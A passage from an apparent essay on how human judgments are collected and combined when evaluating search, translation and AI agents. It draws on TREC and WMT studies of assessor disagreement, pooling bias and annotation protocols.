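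The same paper warns about search results produced with a lot of human involvement. In TREC's legal track, where teams worked with lawyers' document requests, correcting the assessors' errors changed the systems' relative scores considerably. A team that settles on its own reading of a request may apply it to hundreds of documents, so its score depends on whether the assessor reads the request the same way.

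### The 2025 repeat

Voorhees's topics came with descriptions and narratives, and her assessors made yes-or-no judgments. In many newer collections, assessors see only a short query and choose among several grades of relevance. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the old result still holds for such collections. It uses the 2019 collection from TREC's Deep Learning track, which has 43 queries from Bing users and 8.8 million short passages. The collection's four relevance grades run from "non-relevant" to "perfectly relevant".

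Eight academics who work on search were the new annotators, two for each topic. They judged every passage that the original assessor had graded above non-relevant, plus 800 of those graded non-relevant. Each annotator judged about 1,125 passages on average, without seeing the original grades.

In the four groups of topics, overlap with the original assessor was only 0.11 to 0.19 on four grades. It rose to between 0.45 and 0.48 when Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to relevant and non-relevant. They describe overlap as shared judgments divided by all judgments. Voorhees used a slightly different measure, so these figures are only loosely comparable with older ones. Cohen's kappa was also low, at 0.11 to 0.19 on four grades and about 0.3 on two.

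The two new annotators agreed better with each other, with overlaps of 0.42 to 0.63 on four grades. They worked from the same instructions in the same setting, which probably helped. But their kappa was only 0.19 to 0.27, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance.

Many of the disagreements came from ambiguous queries. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined someone with medical knowledge who needed only the link between the two conditions, and rejected almost everything. Both readings are reasonable. In nine cases an annotator gave the top grade to a passage the original assessor had called non-relevant. Some of these passages never named their subject. For example, a passage about goldfish might say only "they", and the annotators differed on whether that was good enough.

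Even so, the ranking of systems held up well. When Parry and colleagues drew answer keys as Voorhees had, with the original assessor among the choices, the average tau was 0.897. With keys from the new annotators alone, it was 0.879. For Voorhees's study, they report a tau of 0.890 and an overlap of 0.36. Researchers often treat two rankings as equivalent when tau is about 0.9 or higher, so the new results are borderline.

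The ranks of systems built on language models changed more than the overall figure suggests. RankGPT, which uses a language model to order passages, fell significantly when it used GPT-4o to reorder results from BM25, a classic keyword method. It was steadier when it started from a stronger search system's results. Several small models trained to imitate larger ones also changed places considerably, and RankZephyr, another model of this type, often rose. For a given difference in score, the pairs that swapped most often usually consisted of a system based on a large language model and one based on an older kind of neural network.

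### Can a test collection expire?

Parry and colleagues suspect that some systems have become too well adapted to the original assessors' opinions. This can happen even if nobody trained a system directly on the answer key. Researchers have probably tested on this collection hundreds of times. They keep the designs that score well and use the successful models to train new ones. Each round of selection can favour whatever the original assessors happened to like, including their particular readings of ambiguous queries. A system that scored well because of those readings should lose ground when equally competent people judge the same passages, as some systems did.

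Disagreement between assessors may also limit how high a score can usefully go. Parry and colleagues ranked the passages by their annotators' grades and scored that ranking against the original key, as they would for a search system, using nDCG over the first ten results (nDCG@10). The annotators' averaged grades scored 0.81, give or take about 0.05. The best systems, RankZephyr and RankGPT, already score between 0.78 and 0.80. If a system scored much higher than people do, the extra gains might come from predicting one assessor's tastes, and the collection would no longer show which system is better.

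I find the first part of this argument more convincing than the second, because a system can legitimately match an assessor better than another person does. Suppose each person's judgment combines a shared opinion with an equally large personal deviation. Two people's judgments would then correlate at 0.5. A system that reproduced only the shared opinion would correlate at 0.71 with either person, because it would add no deviation of its own. Averaging two people's grades, as Parry and colleagues did, raises the human correlation only to 0.58. A score above 0.81 would therefore be a reason to collect fresh judgments, but it would not prove overfitting.

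The lost ranks are more direct evidence, but they have more than one possible cause. Parry and colleagues themselves think RankGPT fell probably because it is sensitive to the order of the passages it receives. The collection also still has uses. When they measured the share of relevant passages that appeared in the first hundred results, the annotators' averaged grades scored 0.86 and the best systems about 0.67, although the annotators had the easier job of sorting passages that others had already found.

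### What carries over to agents

The reassuring result applies to the order of systems whose average quality clearly differs. Scores do change with the assessor, and most systems scored lower under Parry and colleagues' new judgments. NIST makes the same distinction in its reply to critics of test collections, saying that the collections are meant to give relative scores, not absolute ones. Saracevic adds that results on individual topics depend heavily on who judges them. In a later study of web search, Voorhees found that the order of systems can also change when only highly relevant documents count. Assessors in that study agreed on the best page for a topic only 34 per cent of the time. Agent benchmarks that reward only excellent work may have the same problem.

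Using too few tasks is another danger. Wallis and Thom compared two search techniques on seven queries in 1996, and the winner depended on which answer key they used. Their judges agreed on 48 per cent of relevant documents, a higher rate than in most of the studies where the ranking stayed the same. But the two techniques had similar scores, and seven queries were too few to separate them.

BASALT is in the same position, with only four tasks and close scores among its leading teams. EverydayBench and GDPval's human-graded subset each have more tasks than the 48 topics in Voorhees's first experiment. But a search topic's score is based on many documents, while an agent's task often produces a single verdict, so fifty agent tasks usually provide less information than fifty topics. Different people may also judge different agents on the same task, and then a strict judge doesn't affect all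 the agents equally.

Random errors in yes-or-no verdicts also make agents look more alike than they are. Suppose that experts are wrong 18 per cent of the time, the rough estimate for GDPval. If they are equally likely to misjudge a win and a loss, the measured gap between two agents is 1 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.64 of the real one. If one agent should win 60 per cent of its comparisons and another should win 50 per cent, they would appear only 6.4 points apart. More tasks would make that figure more precise, but would not bring it closer to the real gap of 10 points.

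The 2025 study, whose annotators had no description of what the user wanted, suggests that vague instructions threaten rankings less than one might expect. They matter more if one agent consistently interprets the instructions the same way the judges do. Shared bias is the greater worry for agents, because people judge finished work that can be made to look good, as GPT-5's gains from better formatting on GDPval suggest. Hiring more experts won't correct this bias if they are all too easily impressed by a polished slide deck.

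The campaigns are least reassuring for evaluators who want to know how often an agent does something harmful. If an agent does so in 1 per cent of its attempts, and the judges catch 90 per cent of these cases but wrongly flag 2 per cent of the harmless attempts, they will report a rate of 2.9 per cent, and about two thirds of the attempts they flag will be harmless. Given enough attempts, the judges would still rank this agent as safer than one that does harm twice as often, but they would report a rate of 3.8 per cent for the second agent, which is less than a third higher.

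## How should differing judgments be collected and combined?

Organisers can decide who judges, what the judges do, how many of them see each item and how to handle conflicting verdicts, but they can't make the judges agree. WMT's translation campaigns illustrate these choices well because their organisers have replaced the judging procedure several times.

### Who should judge

TREC usually has the assessor who wrote a topic judge the results for it, since that person knows best what they wanted to find. Someone who asks an agent to plan a holiday can judge the plan for the same reason, but someone who asks for a tax return may not notice that it is wrong. Translation is an extreme case, because people who need a translation usually can't read the original. WMT has therefore relied on other judges, at first participating researchers, later crowd workers as well, and now mostly paid linguists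 and translators.

Freitag and colleagues gave the main argument against crowd workers in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). They asked professional translators to mark the errors in output from the leading WMT systems of 2020, for English–German and Chinese–English. Their ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. But the professionals marked errors while the crowd workers gave overall scores, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to expertise.

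WMT's current annotators, whom it describes as professionals, have widely varying backgrounds. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) lists translators with up to 25 years' experience for Icelandic and university researchers and students for Czech. WMT used employees of an AI company who normally rate chatbot answers for Italian, and high performers from a crowd platform for six other languages.

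Such differences may matter a lot. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled translators marked errors in translations that WMT's assessors had already judged. The translators marked 90 per cent of the errors in the WMT data, but WMT's assessors had marked only 21 per cent of the errors the translators did. A separate round of annotation using WMT's own protocol covered 52 per cent of the translators' marks, so the instructions alone do not explain the shortfall. However, marking more errors tends to raise coverage, and some of the translators' extra marks may be matters of taste.

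How well judges agree depends partly on what they are judging, so agreement alone is not a safe basis for choosing them. In 2025, all the annotators for a language pair completed the same control task, and Kocmi and colleagues report that their scores correlated at 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic and 0.17 for English–Maasai. The Arabic systems' averages ran from about 1 to 77 out of 100, partly because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, so it was easy to tell good output from useless output. All the Maasai translations, including the human one, averaged below 10, so annotators had few clear differences in quality to agree on. For Chinese, all the averages lay between 70 and 89, and the correlation was 0.23. The Chinese annotators had much finer distinctions to make than the Arabic ones, so their lower agreement does not necessarily mean they were worse judges.

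### What should judges do?

For many years, until 2016, WMT relied on relative ranking. Each judge ranked several translations of the same sentence, usually five, with ties allowed. Ranking five translations gave ten pairwise verdicts, which the organisers combined using rating models like the one BASALT used. But like BASALT's ratings, a ranking shows only how the translations compare with each other, not how good they are. The method also becomes impractical when judges compare whole documents instead of sentences.

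WMT's next main method, from 2017, was direct assessment. The judge sees one translation and scores it from 0 to 100, and organisers can average the scores without a rating model. Judges use the scale differently, so WMT standardised each judge's scores, much as BASALT's organisers standardised the ratings for each task. This works only if the judges see a similar mix of systems. If one judge's mean is 80 because they saw mostly strong systems, and another's is 60 because they saw mostly weak ones, standardising removes a real difference of 20 points. A score alone is also hard to check, because a judge might give a 70 for a wrong number in the text or for a style they dislike.

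Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the method that Freitag and colleagues used, replaces the overall impression with a list of errors. An expert marks each error in the text, gives it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and calls it major or minor. A program, rather than the expert, then computes the score by adding up penalties, which in Freitag's scheme were usually 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one.

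MQM makes verdicts easier to check, but which of two translations ranks higher can depend on the penalties. With penalties of 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, a translation with two major errors (10 points) ranks below one with nine minor errors (9 points). WMT (2026) uses penalties of 10 and 2.5 in its task for automatic error detection, which would reverse the order because the first translation would lose 20 points and the second 22.5. MQM is also slow and needs trained experts, and in 2025 WMT used it for only two of 16 language pairs.

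For most of the others it used error span annotation (ESA), which it had introduced the year before. Judges still mark errors as major or minor, but they don't categorize them, and they finish by giving a score from 0 to 100. Marking errors is meant to make judges look closely before they choose a score, which isn't calculated from the marks. ESA is cheaper than MQM and has no fixed weights, but judges again differ in how they use the scale.

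For 2026, WMT moved to contrastive ESA, in which the judge sees several translations of the same document side by side and marks and scores each one. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on ten English–Japanese translations of each of 97 passages, nine by machines and one by a human. In the table, stability is the average Kendall's tau between the ranking from part of the data and the ranking from all of it.

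| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Errors marked per passage | Average gap between two annotators' scores | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 0.80 |

Annotators needed 31 per cent less time when three translations were on screen, and their scores were closer together, so Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three. However, they also marked fewer errors, and the time per marked error fell by only 13 per cent, which suggests that part of the saving came from less thorough work.

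A strong competitor on the same screen lowered a translation's score by only about half a point on average. But scores from different layouts are not on the same scale. The human translation averaged 75.5 when annotators saw one translation at a time and 81.3 when they saw three, and its rank rose from fifth to third.

The new protocol also describes what the scores mean. A translation between 65 and 80 needs "light proofreading", while one between 45 and 60 is usable only after substantial revision. In a smaller test with one translation on screen, these descriptions and the clearer instructions reduced the average gap between annotators from 15.9 to 13.4 points, although judging took 11 per cent longer. Evaluators of agents could easily add similar descriptions to their scales. A manager who is unsure whether a report deserves 60 or 70 can probably still say whether it needs proofreading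 or rewriting.

### How many judges per item?

Suppose that n tasks each get m judges. An agent's true score varies from task to task with standard deviation s_task, and individual verdicts vary around the true score with standard deviation s_judge. The variance of the agent's average score is then

s_task²/n + s_judge²/(nm).

The total number of judgments is nm. If the budget fixes that number, the second term is also fixed, and the only way to reduce the variance is to use more tasks.

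Suppose 300 judgments are available and scores run from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across tasks (s_task) and 0.4 across judgments of the same task (s_judge). Judging 300 tasks once each gives a standard error of √(0.09/300 + 0.16/300), or 0.029. Judging 100 tasks three times each gives √(0.09/100 + 0.16/300), or 0.038. With 100 tasks, even infallible judges would leave a standard error of 0.030, because the result would still depend on which tasks were sampled.

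WMT has moved in this direction, and in 2025 two people judged every passage under ESA. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) found more than one judgment for only 19 per cent of the combinations of system and passage in the 102,060 judgments that WMT released in 2026.

Using several judges per task is still worthwhile when tasks are expensive. If each new task has its own cost, the best number of judges per task is (s_judge/s_task) × √(cost of a task/cost of a judgment). For the values above and a task that costs nine times as much as a judgment, that is (0.4/0.3) × 3 = 4. A GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours and a comparison takes over an hour, so with the same standard deviations the formula would give about three and a half judges, and OpenAI used three. But a benchmark's owner pays for each task once and can then test many models on it, which favours more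 tasks and fewer judges on each.

Organisers also need repeat judgments on some items, though not all, to measure agreement and find careless judges. WMT's 2025 control task was a small, fixed set of items that let organisers directly compare all the annotators for a language pair.

The variance formula assumes that each verdict's error is independent, but a lenient judge makes much the same error on every task. Suppose five people share the work, each task has one judge, and the judges' leniency varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. This adds an error of 0.1/√5, or 0.045, to an agent's average, which is more than the 0.029 calculated above. Adding tasks doesn't reduce this error unless more judges are added too.

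Differences in judges' leniency affect a ranking only if the judges see different systems. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in their paper on *Pearmut*, the annotation software that WMT used in 2026, point out that this can happen even with random assignment, because a pessimistic annotator may happen to see one system more often.

Organisers can also divide the judgments unevenly between systems. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, start with a few judgments of every system and then concentrate on the leaders. One of their methods picks the next system to judge with probability proportional to 1/rank. With four systems, the current leader would get 48 per cent of the new judgments and the others 24, 16 and 12 per cent. In simulations with judgments from 37 WMT campaigns, average agreement with the full ranking rose from 0.924 to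 0.951, measured by a version of Kendall's tau that gives most weight to the top places.

Under this scheme, annotators judge more items for some systems than for others, so a system might score higher because its items were easier. To account for this when organisers choose items by difficulty, Zouhar and colleagues treat each score as the sum of the system's quality, the item's difficulty and noise, and estimate quality and difficulty together. They also warn that annotators may change their standards as the translations they see get better.

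WMT (2026) planned to use uneven sampling so that people could judge nearly all systems, whereas in earlier years it had used automatic metrics to choose which ones they saw. This sampling suits a contest to find the best system, but an evaluation meant to identify dangerous agents would need to collect more judgments of the worst ones.

### How should verdicts be combined?

The way scores are averaged can change a system's rank. Kanojia and colleagues entered their own translations in WMT26, which scored 75.8 and came thirteenth of 44 systems when scores were averaged over passages, but scored 67.4 and came twentieth when scores were averaged within each document first. Each spoken document counted as a single passage, while a software document could contain up to 37. Spoken material therefore made up 20 per cent of the passages but 66 per cent of the documents, and these translations were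 weakest on it. Human-corrected machine translations rose from eighth place to second under the same change. Agent benchmarks face the same choice when some tasks have many more rubric items than others, and organisers should decide how to average before they see the results.

When several people give a yes-or-no verdict on the same item, the simplest rule is a majority vote. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 90 per cent of the time. But a vote treats all judges as equally reliable. If judge P is right 90 per cent of the time and judges Q and R only 60 per cent, the majority of the three is right 79 per cent of the time, so the organisers would do better to ask P alone.

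Usually nobody knows these rates in advance. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates them from the verdicts themselves, originally to combine doctors' assessments of patients. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority votes, and calculates how often each judge departs from them, separately for items that provisionally pass and fail, because a judge may be generous rather than careless. It then updates the answers, giving more weight to the judges who now seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

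Suppose P passes a piece of work that Q and R fail. If the work was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, the rates above give odds of (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1 that it is good, but a majority vote would fail it.

The method needs judges who overlap on many items, so it can't help a benchmark with one judge per task. It also assumes that judges make their errors independently. If Q and R both like polished slides while P, an accountant, checks the figures, the method may rate P as the least reliable. Organisers can guard against this by including some items whose answers experts have already settled.

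Another option is adjudication, in which someone looks at the conflicting verdicts and decides. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar procedure on news translations from WMT 2023. Three professional translators marked errors in each document using MQM. One then revised their own marks, and the other two revised each other's. None of them knew whose marks they were revising.

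Translators who revised a colleague's error marks deleted 21 to 25 per cent of them and added new ones equal to more than half the original number. Those who revised their own marks deleted only about 10 per cent and added 30 to 41 per cent. Much of the apparent disagreement is probably oversight, since even the same person finds many more errors on a second reading.

Revision also increased agreement between separate annotators. Riley and colleagues measured how often two people's marks agreed on whether one translation was better than, worse than or as good as another. After both sets of marks were revised, agreement rose from about 0.53 to 0.57 for Chinese–English and from about 0.57 to 0.65 for English–German. They take this as a sign of higher quality, which is reasonable because the two sets came from different people. Translators who started from a program's marks also agreed more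 with the revised human marks than those who started from nothing, and took slightly less time.

Revisers may trust the annotations they are given too readily. Riley and colleagues deliberately marked false major errors in one document per language pair. On average, revisers left 13 per cent of these marks untouched in Chinese–English and 25 per cent in English–German, and one translator left 79 per cent. An adjudicator should therefore form an opinion before looking at the earlier verdicts, if time allows.

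This evidence counts against majority voting on long records of an agent's work, where a judge can easily miss a single bad step. If one judge in three reports that the agent deleted a file it should have kept, the other two may have overlooked the deletion, so somebody should check the record instead of counting votes.

### When is disagreement worth keeping?

Voting, Dawid and Skene's method and adjudication all produce one verdict per item. The organisers of the Learning with Disagreements shared tasks, held in 2021, 2023 and 2025, object that many items have no single correct label. The 2025 edition included data on irony and sarcasm, which people often perceive differently. Participants' systems had to predict either the distribution of the annotators' labels or the label each annotator would give.

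Suppose that six people in ten call a remark sarcastic. One system predicts that 60 per cent will do so, and another predicts 100 per cent. Both are right if they are scored against the majority label. But if the score is the distance between predicted and actual shares, the first system has no error and the second is off by 40 points because it predicted no disagreement.

The same information can matter for agents. Imagine that 60 per cent of users like agent A's work on every task, while everyone likes agent B's work on 60 per cent of the tasks and nobody likes it on the rest. Both average 60 per cent approval. With enough judges, a majority vote on each task would give A a perfect score and B only 60 per cent, although users were dissatisfied with A just as often as with B. The two agents also need different improvements. B's developers should find out why it fails on certain tasks, while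 A may need to ask users what they want.

There are also good arguments for a single standard. An agent usually has to deliver one result, even when opinions differ. Some disagreements are mistakes, and a benchmark that preserves them treats a judge's misreading of the task as a different point of view. In the translation data, many of the differences arose because one person had missed an error.

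Keeping the distribution also takes many judges. If 80 per cent of users would approve of a piece of work, three randomly chosen judges will split two to one in favour 38 per cent of the time. If only 60 per cent would approve, the same split occurs 43 per cent of the time, so it is almost useless for telling the two cases apart. Estimating the approval rate for a single task to within 10 percentage points takes up to about 100 judges. Using one judge per task is the most efficient way to estimate an agent's average score, but it can't show where people disagree. A reasonable compromise is to have one judge for most tasks and many judges for a small sample.

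A single standard suits behaviour that is right or wrong regardless of who the user is. An agent should calculate a total correctly, pay the right account, keep private data private and stay within its permissions. When judges disagree about such things, or about whether a dose of medicine is safe, an expert should check the evidence and decide, rather than the judges taking a vote.

The distribution of judgments is more useful than the average for tone, level of detail, visual style, and how often an agent should stop to ask. People can legitimately differ on these, and the average may match no one's preference. If half of users want an agent to confirm every purchase and half find this irritating, an agent that confirms some purchases could annoy both groups.

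Many requests contain both kinds of question. For the backpacking bag under $75, benchmark designers can ask assessors about price and comfort separately, correct any errors in the answers about price, and keep the spread of answers about comfort. If the person who made the request is available, their opinion on comfort should count for more than a panel's.

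## What happens to systems that were not in the pool?

Under pooling, documents that assessors have not read count as not relevant. This does little harm to the participating systems, because assessors read their top results. But a later system may return good documents that nobody judged, just as an agent may solve a task in a way that nobody foresaw when writing the rubric. In the slides *Building Reusable Test Collections*, Voorhees calls a collection fair if it has no bias against the systems that helped to build it, and reusable if it is also fair to systems that did not.

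### How a good system gets a bad score

A depth-k pool contains the top k documents from each run that the organisers include. For TREC-8 in 1999, NIST took the top 100 documents from 71 runs for each of 50 topics. With no overlap between runs, assessors would have had 7,100 documents to read per topic, but the runs overlapped so much that they had only about 1,740 per topic, which required 86,830 judgments in total.

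Suppose that only documents 1, 2, 3 and 4 are relevant to a topic. Systems A and B take part in the campaign, and C appears a year later. Each system returns three documents, and the organisers pool to depth three. The pool contains documents 1, 2, 5 and 6, so the answer key lists only 1 and 2 as relevant.

| System | Results, in order | Average precision with the pooled key | Average precision with all four relevant documents known |
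|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 2, 6, 1 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| C | 3, 4, 1 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

C is the best of the three, since everything it returned is relevant, but the pooled key puts it far behind the others. C gets no credit for documents 3 and 4, which also lower its score by pushing document 1 down to third place. If C had taken part, assessors would have judged both 3 and 4. The key does put A and B in the right order, although it doubles their scores.

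### Leaving out one participant

In 1998, Zobel proposed a way to estimate this effect using only the campaign's own runs. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues call it the leave-out-uniques test in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (2007). The tester scores a pooled run as usual, deletes from the answer key every relevant document that only this run contributed, and then scores the run again. The second score is what the run would have received if its developers had not taken part. The tester repeats this for every run and averages the changes. A stricter version deletes the documents that only one group contributed, because a group's runs are often very similar. If C had joined the campaign in the example, documents 3 and 4 would be its unique contributions, and leaving them out would cut its score from 0.75 to 0.17.

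The changes were small for early TREC collections. Zobel found an average of 0.5 per cent for TREC-5 and 2.2 per cent for TREC-3, and the stricter version gave 0.8 per cent for TREC-8. Scores can change by as much when organisers use different assessors or topics, so researchers considered these collections reusable. The changes were larger for two collections for searching across languages, at 6.3 and 8.0 per cent, which Buckley and colleagues attribute to low participation in some of the languages.

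The test can detect a problem only if some participant found documents that the others missed. In the example without C, A and B both found documents 1 and 2, so neither contributed a unique document and the average change is zero. A collection that gives C a badly wrong score would therefore pass with a perfect result. A large change is a good reason to distrust a collection, but a small change is weak evidence for trusting it when the runs resemble each other.

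### TREC-8, more than twenty years later

A more direct test is to run new systems on an old collection and have people judge the documents those systems find. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) did this for TREC-8 in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* Critics had argued that neural systems, which learn from examples how queries relate to texts, would find relevant documents that older systems had missed, and that old collections would therefore underrate the neural systems.

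Voorhees and colleagues made five new runs, three with neural models and two with the keyword method BM25. They pooled the top 50 documents from these and from 52 of the original runs that had not contributed to the 1999 pool. Of the pooled documents, 3,842 had not been judged before. Assessors found only 158 of these relevant, about 4 per cent, and none for 18 of the 50 topics. Adding the new judgments to the key hardly changed the ranking of all 134 runs. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.993 for mean average precision and 0.999 for precision in the top ten.

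These values are limited evidence about the five new systems, because only about 7 per cent of the pairs of runs include one of them. Better evidence is that none of the five moved by more than two places in the ranking by mean average precision. No run gained more than 23 relevant documents, fewer than one for every two topics. Results on single topics were less reliable. On one topic where most automatic systems did very badly, a neural run rose 53 places when its average precision went from 0.002 to 0.019.

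The experiment's main weakness is that the neural systems were not very good. Voorhees and colleagues had trained them on other data without adapting them to this collection, and two of the three scored below plain BM25. A stronger system might find more unjudged relevant documents. But its score under the old key would be misleading only if it ranked many such documents above most of the known relevant ones, on many topics. Voorhees and colleagues think this unlikely, though they accept that only judging the entire collection could rule it out.

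They credit the result to deep pools and a diverse set of good runs, especially the manual runs. In a manual run a person helps the system, for instance by rewording queries or by reading some results and searching again. Manual runs alone had supplied 1,131 of the collection's 4,728 relevant documents, and the new pools would have recovered fewer than 100 of these. Yet deleting the documents that only manual runs had found still left a tau of 0.98. The manual runs were so far ahead that they kept their ranks, and the automatic runs lost almost nothing because they had not found those documents. The extra documents therefore mattered little for the systems in this experiment, though they would matter more for a future system that searches as well as a person does.

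Shallow pools give a much worse result. In *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) used runs from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track. They pooled the top ten results from about half of the track's 11 traditional runs and ranked the neural systems using only the judgments from that pool. Tau between this ranking and the one from the full set of judgments averaged only 0.68 for documents and 0.57 for passages, using nDCG over the first ten results. When they built the pools from half of the neural runs instead, tau for the remaining neural systems was 0.84 for documents and 0.87 for passages.

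Part of this difference may arise because the track had more than twice as many neural runs as traditional ones. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that larger and more varied pools might have done better. Their finding is compatible with the one for TREC-8, whose pools were ten times as deep and drew on 71 runs. Old judgments can be fair to a new kind of system, but not if they come from a handful of similar runs pooled to depth ten.

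### When the pool fills up

The necessary pool depth also depends on the size of the collection. In 2005 TREC built the AQUAINT collection from about a million news stories, reusing 50 topics from a collection half that size. NIST pooled the top 55 documents from each of 50 runs. The runs were more varied than usual, so NIST expected good judgments.

One run, from Buckley's company Sabir Research, took its search terms largely from documents that assessors had found relevant to the same topics in the older collection. It put 2,750 documents into the pool. About 405 of them were relevant documents that no other run had contributed, the highest share in the history of TREC's main search tasks. Without these documents in the answer key, the run's mean average precision would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266. The run found them because it searched differently from the others, and its overall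 score was only slightly above the median.

Buckley and colleagues traced the difference to the words in the topics' titles. Most systems rank documents containing those words first. For the same 50 topics, a title word appeared on average in 72 per cent of the relevant documents in AQUAINT and 59 per cent of those in the older collection. The average was 53 per cent for the relevant documents that only Sabir's run had found. Documents with title words had probably filled the pool and crowded out relevant documents that used other words.

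This gets worse as collections grow. Suppose 60 documents in a collection of 500,000 contain a topic's title words. A pool of each system's top 100 documents will also include some without those words. In a collection of 25 million similar documents, about 3,000 would contain the title words, and the same pool might include only those.

TREC's terabyte track used a collection of 25 million web pages. The last column of the table gives the average change in the stricter leave-out-uniques test.

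| Collection | Documents | Share of judged documents that were relevant | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8, main search task | 528,155 | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| AQUAINT | 1,033,461 | 17.4% | 3.2% |
| Terabyte, 2004 | 25,000,000 | 18.3% | 9.6% |
| Terabyte, 2005 | 25,000,000 | 23.0% | 3.9% |

A high share of relevant documents in the pool is a warning sign, because it suggests that systems were still finding relevant documents at the depth where judging stopped. The 2005 terabyte collection looks worst on this measure, but its leave-out-uniques result is fairly good. Most of its runs searched with the title words alone and found much the same documents, so removing one group's unique documents took away little. Buckley and colleagues believe that the collection is biased, but their evidence is circumstantial, since nobody submitted a run as unusual as Sabir's. The runs submitted for AQUAINT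 were varied enough to expose its bias, though they did not prevent it.

A high share of relevant documents among those judged is a warning sign, but not a conclusive one. In TREC-COVID, a 2020 campaign on searching the pandemic literature, almost three quarters of the judged documents were relevant for some topics, yet Voorhees found the ranking of systems stable. For some topics, assessors had judged about 1 per cent of the collection, a very large share for a test collection.

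This bias can only lower a system's score, so if a new method beats the published TREC results on a biased collection, the claim still holds. Comparisons among the pooled systems should also be safe. The danger is that a good method appears to bring no improvement and its developers give up on it. Comparing a new method with a baseline from outside the pool is less reliable, because the bias may have lowered the baseline's score. Buckley and colleagues consider this unlikely when the new method is a variant of a decent baseline.

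### More relevant documents than the budget could find

The Deep Learning track met the same problem in 2021, when its organisers enlarged the collections from 8.8 million to 138 million passages and from 3.2 million to 11.9 million documents. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* that the number of relevant results grew with the collections while the judging budget stayed about the same. They warned participants that the runs contained many unjudged results below the shallow pool.

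In *Too many Relevants*, Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022) conclude that the collection is not reusable. For most topics, the assessors ran out of budget before finding an adequate sample of the relevant documents. This made measures that depend on recall unreliable even for the participating systems. Average precision, for example, divides by the total number of relevant documents, which was unknown.

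Measures that use only the top few results avoid this problem, but on many topics the maximum score was so easy to reach that the measures could not distinguish between systems. In the document task, one run put a relevant document first for all 57 queries, although four other runs had higher nDCG scores. The usual checks on a collection's quality also failed, because they rely on the systems' scores.

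For 2022 the organisers spent the whole judging budget on passages and derived the document judgments from them. They also had assessors judge only one passage from each group of near-duplicates. According to *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), they also changed their query sampling to use queries that had not been used to build the collection. In earlier years the collection had included Bing's search results for the test queries, which made relevant passages plentiful.

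Assessors also dropped a query if at least half of the first 100 or so passages were relevant, or if none were. The remaining queries needed at least 150 judgments, at least four relevant passages and a share of relevant passages below 40 per cent. Seventy-six queries qualified, and Craswell and colleagues are more confident that the resulting collection can be reused.

The test now covers only queries with a limited number of good answers, and a system's lead may depend on that choice. The best neural run for passages beat the best traditional run by 36 per cent in 2021 and by 125 per cent in 2022. Craswell and colleagues suspect that the harder queries explain part of the increase, and they caution against comparing such percentages across years. Dropping the easy queries helps a test separate systems, but its results no longer describe the ordinary mix of requests.

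### Why more relevant documents can make a worse key

Another way to get more from a limited number of judgments is to choose each document to judge based on the judgments so far. "Bandit" methods, named after slot machines, treat each run as a machine and a relevant document as a payout. They keep returning to the runs that have produced relevant documents most often, while sometimes trying others. In simulations on old collections, these methods had matched the quality of pooling with far fewer judgments.

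TREC's Common Core track built a collection this way in 2017, with 1.8 million news articles, 50 topics and 30,030 judgments, about a third as many judgments as for TREC-8. *On Building Fair and Reusable Test Collections using Bandit Techniques* (Voorhees, 2018) reports that the collection was worse than expected. Many of the relevant documents in the key had each been retrieved by only one team, and on 21 of the 50 topics assessors judged over a third of the documents they read to be relevant. Further analysis showed that such methods can be unfair even to participating systems when the number of judgments is small compared with the number of relevant documents.

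Suppose, to take an extreme case, that assessors can judge only ten documents for a topic. Systems A and B each return ten, of which eight are relevant, and the two lists have no document in common. A greedy method that starts with A keeps finding relevant documents and uses all ten judgments on A's list, so A gets a precision of 0.8 and B gets 0. If the assessors instead judged the first five documents from each system, they would still find about eight relevant ones, but A and B would each get about 0.4, which is a fair result because their lists are equally good.

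Voorhees tested a bandit method with an average of 300 judgments per topic. On one topic with 324 relevant documents, a single run had 98 of them in its top 100 and supplied a third of the relevant documents the method found. Voorhees compared the resulting answer key with one from random sampling that used the same number of judgments, and which key ranked the runs more accurately depended on the measure. For precision in the top ten, the bandit key's ranking had a tau of 0.937 with the ranking from the full judgments, and one run fell 11 places. The sampled key's ranking had a tau of 0.999, and no run fell more than one place. For mean average precision, the bandit key did slightly better, with a tau of 0.980 against 0.961 for the sampled key.

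Voorhees concludes that the aim is to find an unbiased set of relevant documents, not necessarily the largest one. A random half of the relevant documents would lower all systems' scores in a similar way and mostly preserve their order. A larger set that came mainly from one system would not affect the systems this evenly. But nobody knows how to guarantee an unbiased set or prove that an existing set is unbiased.

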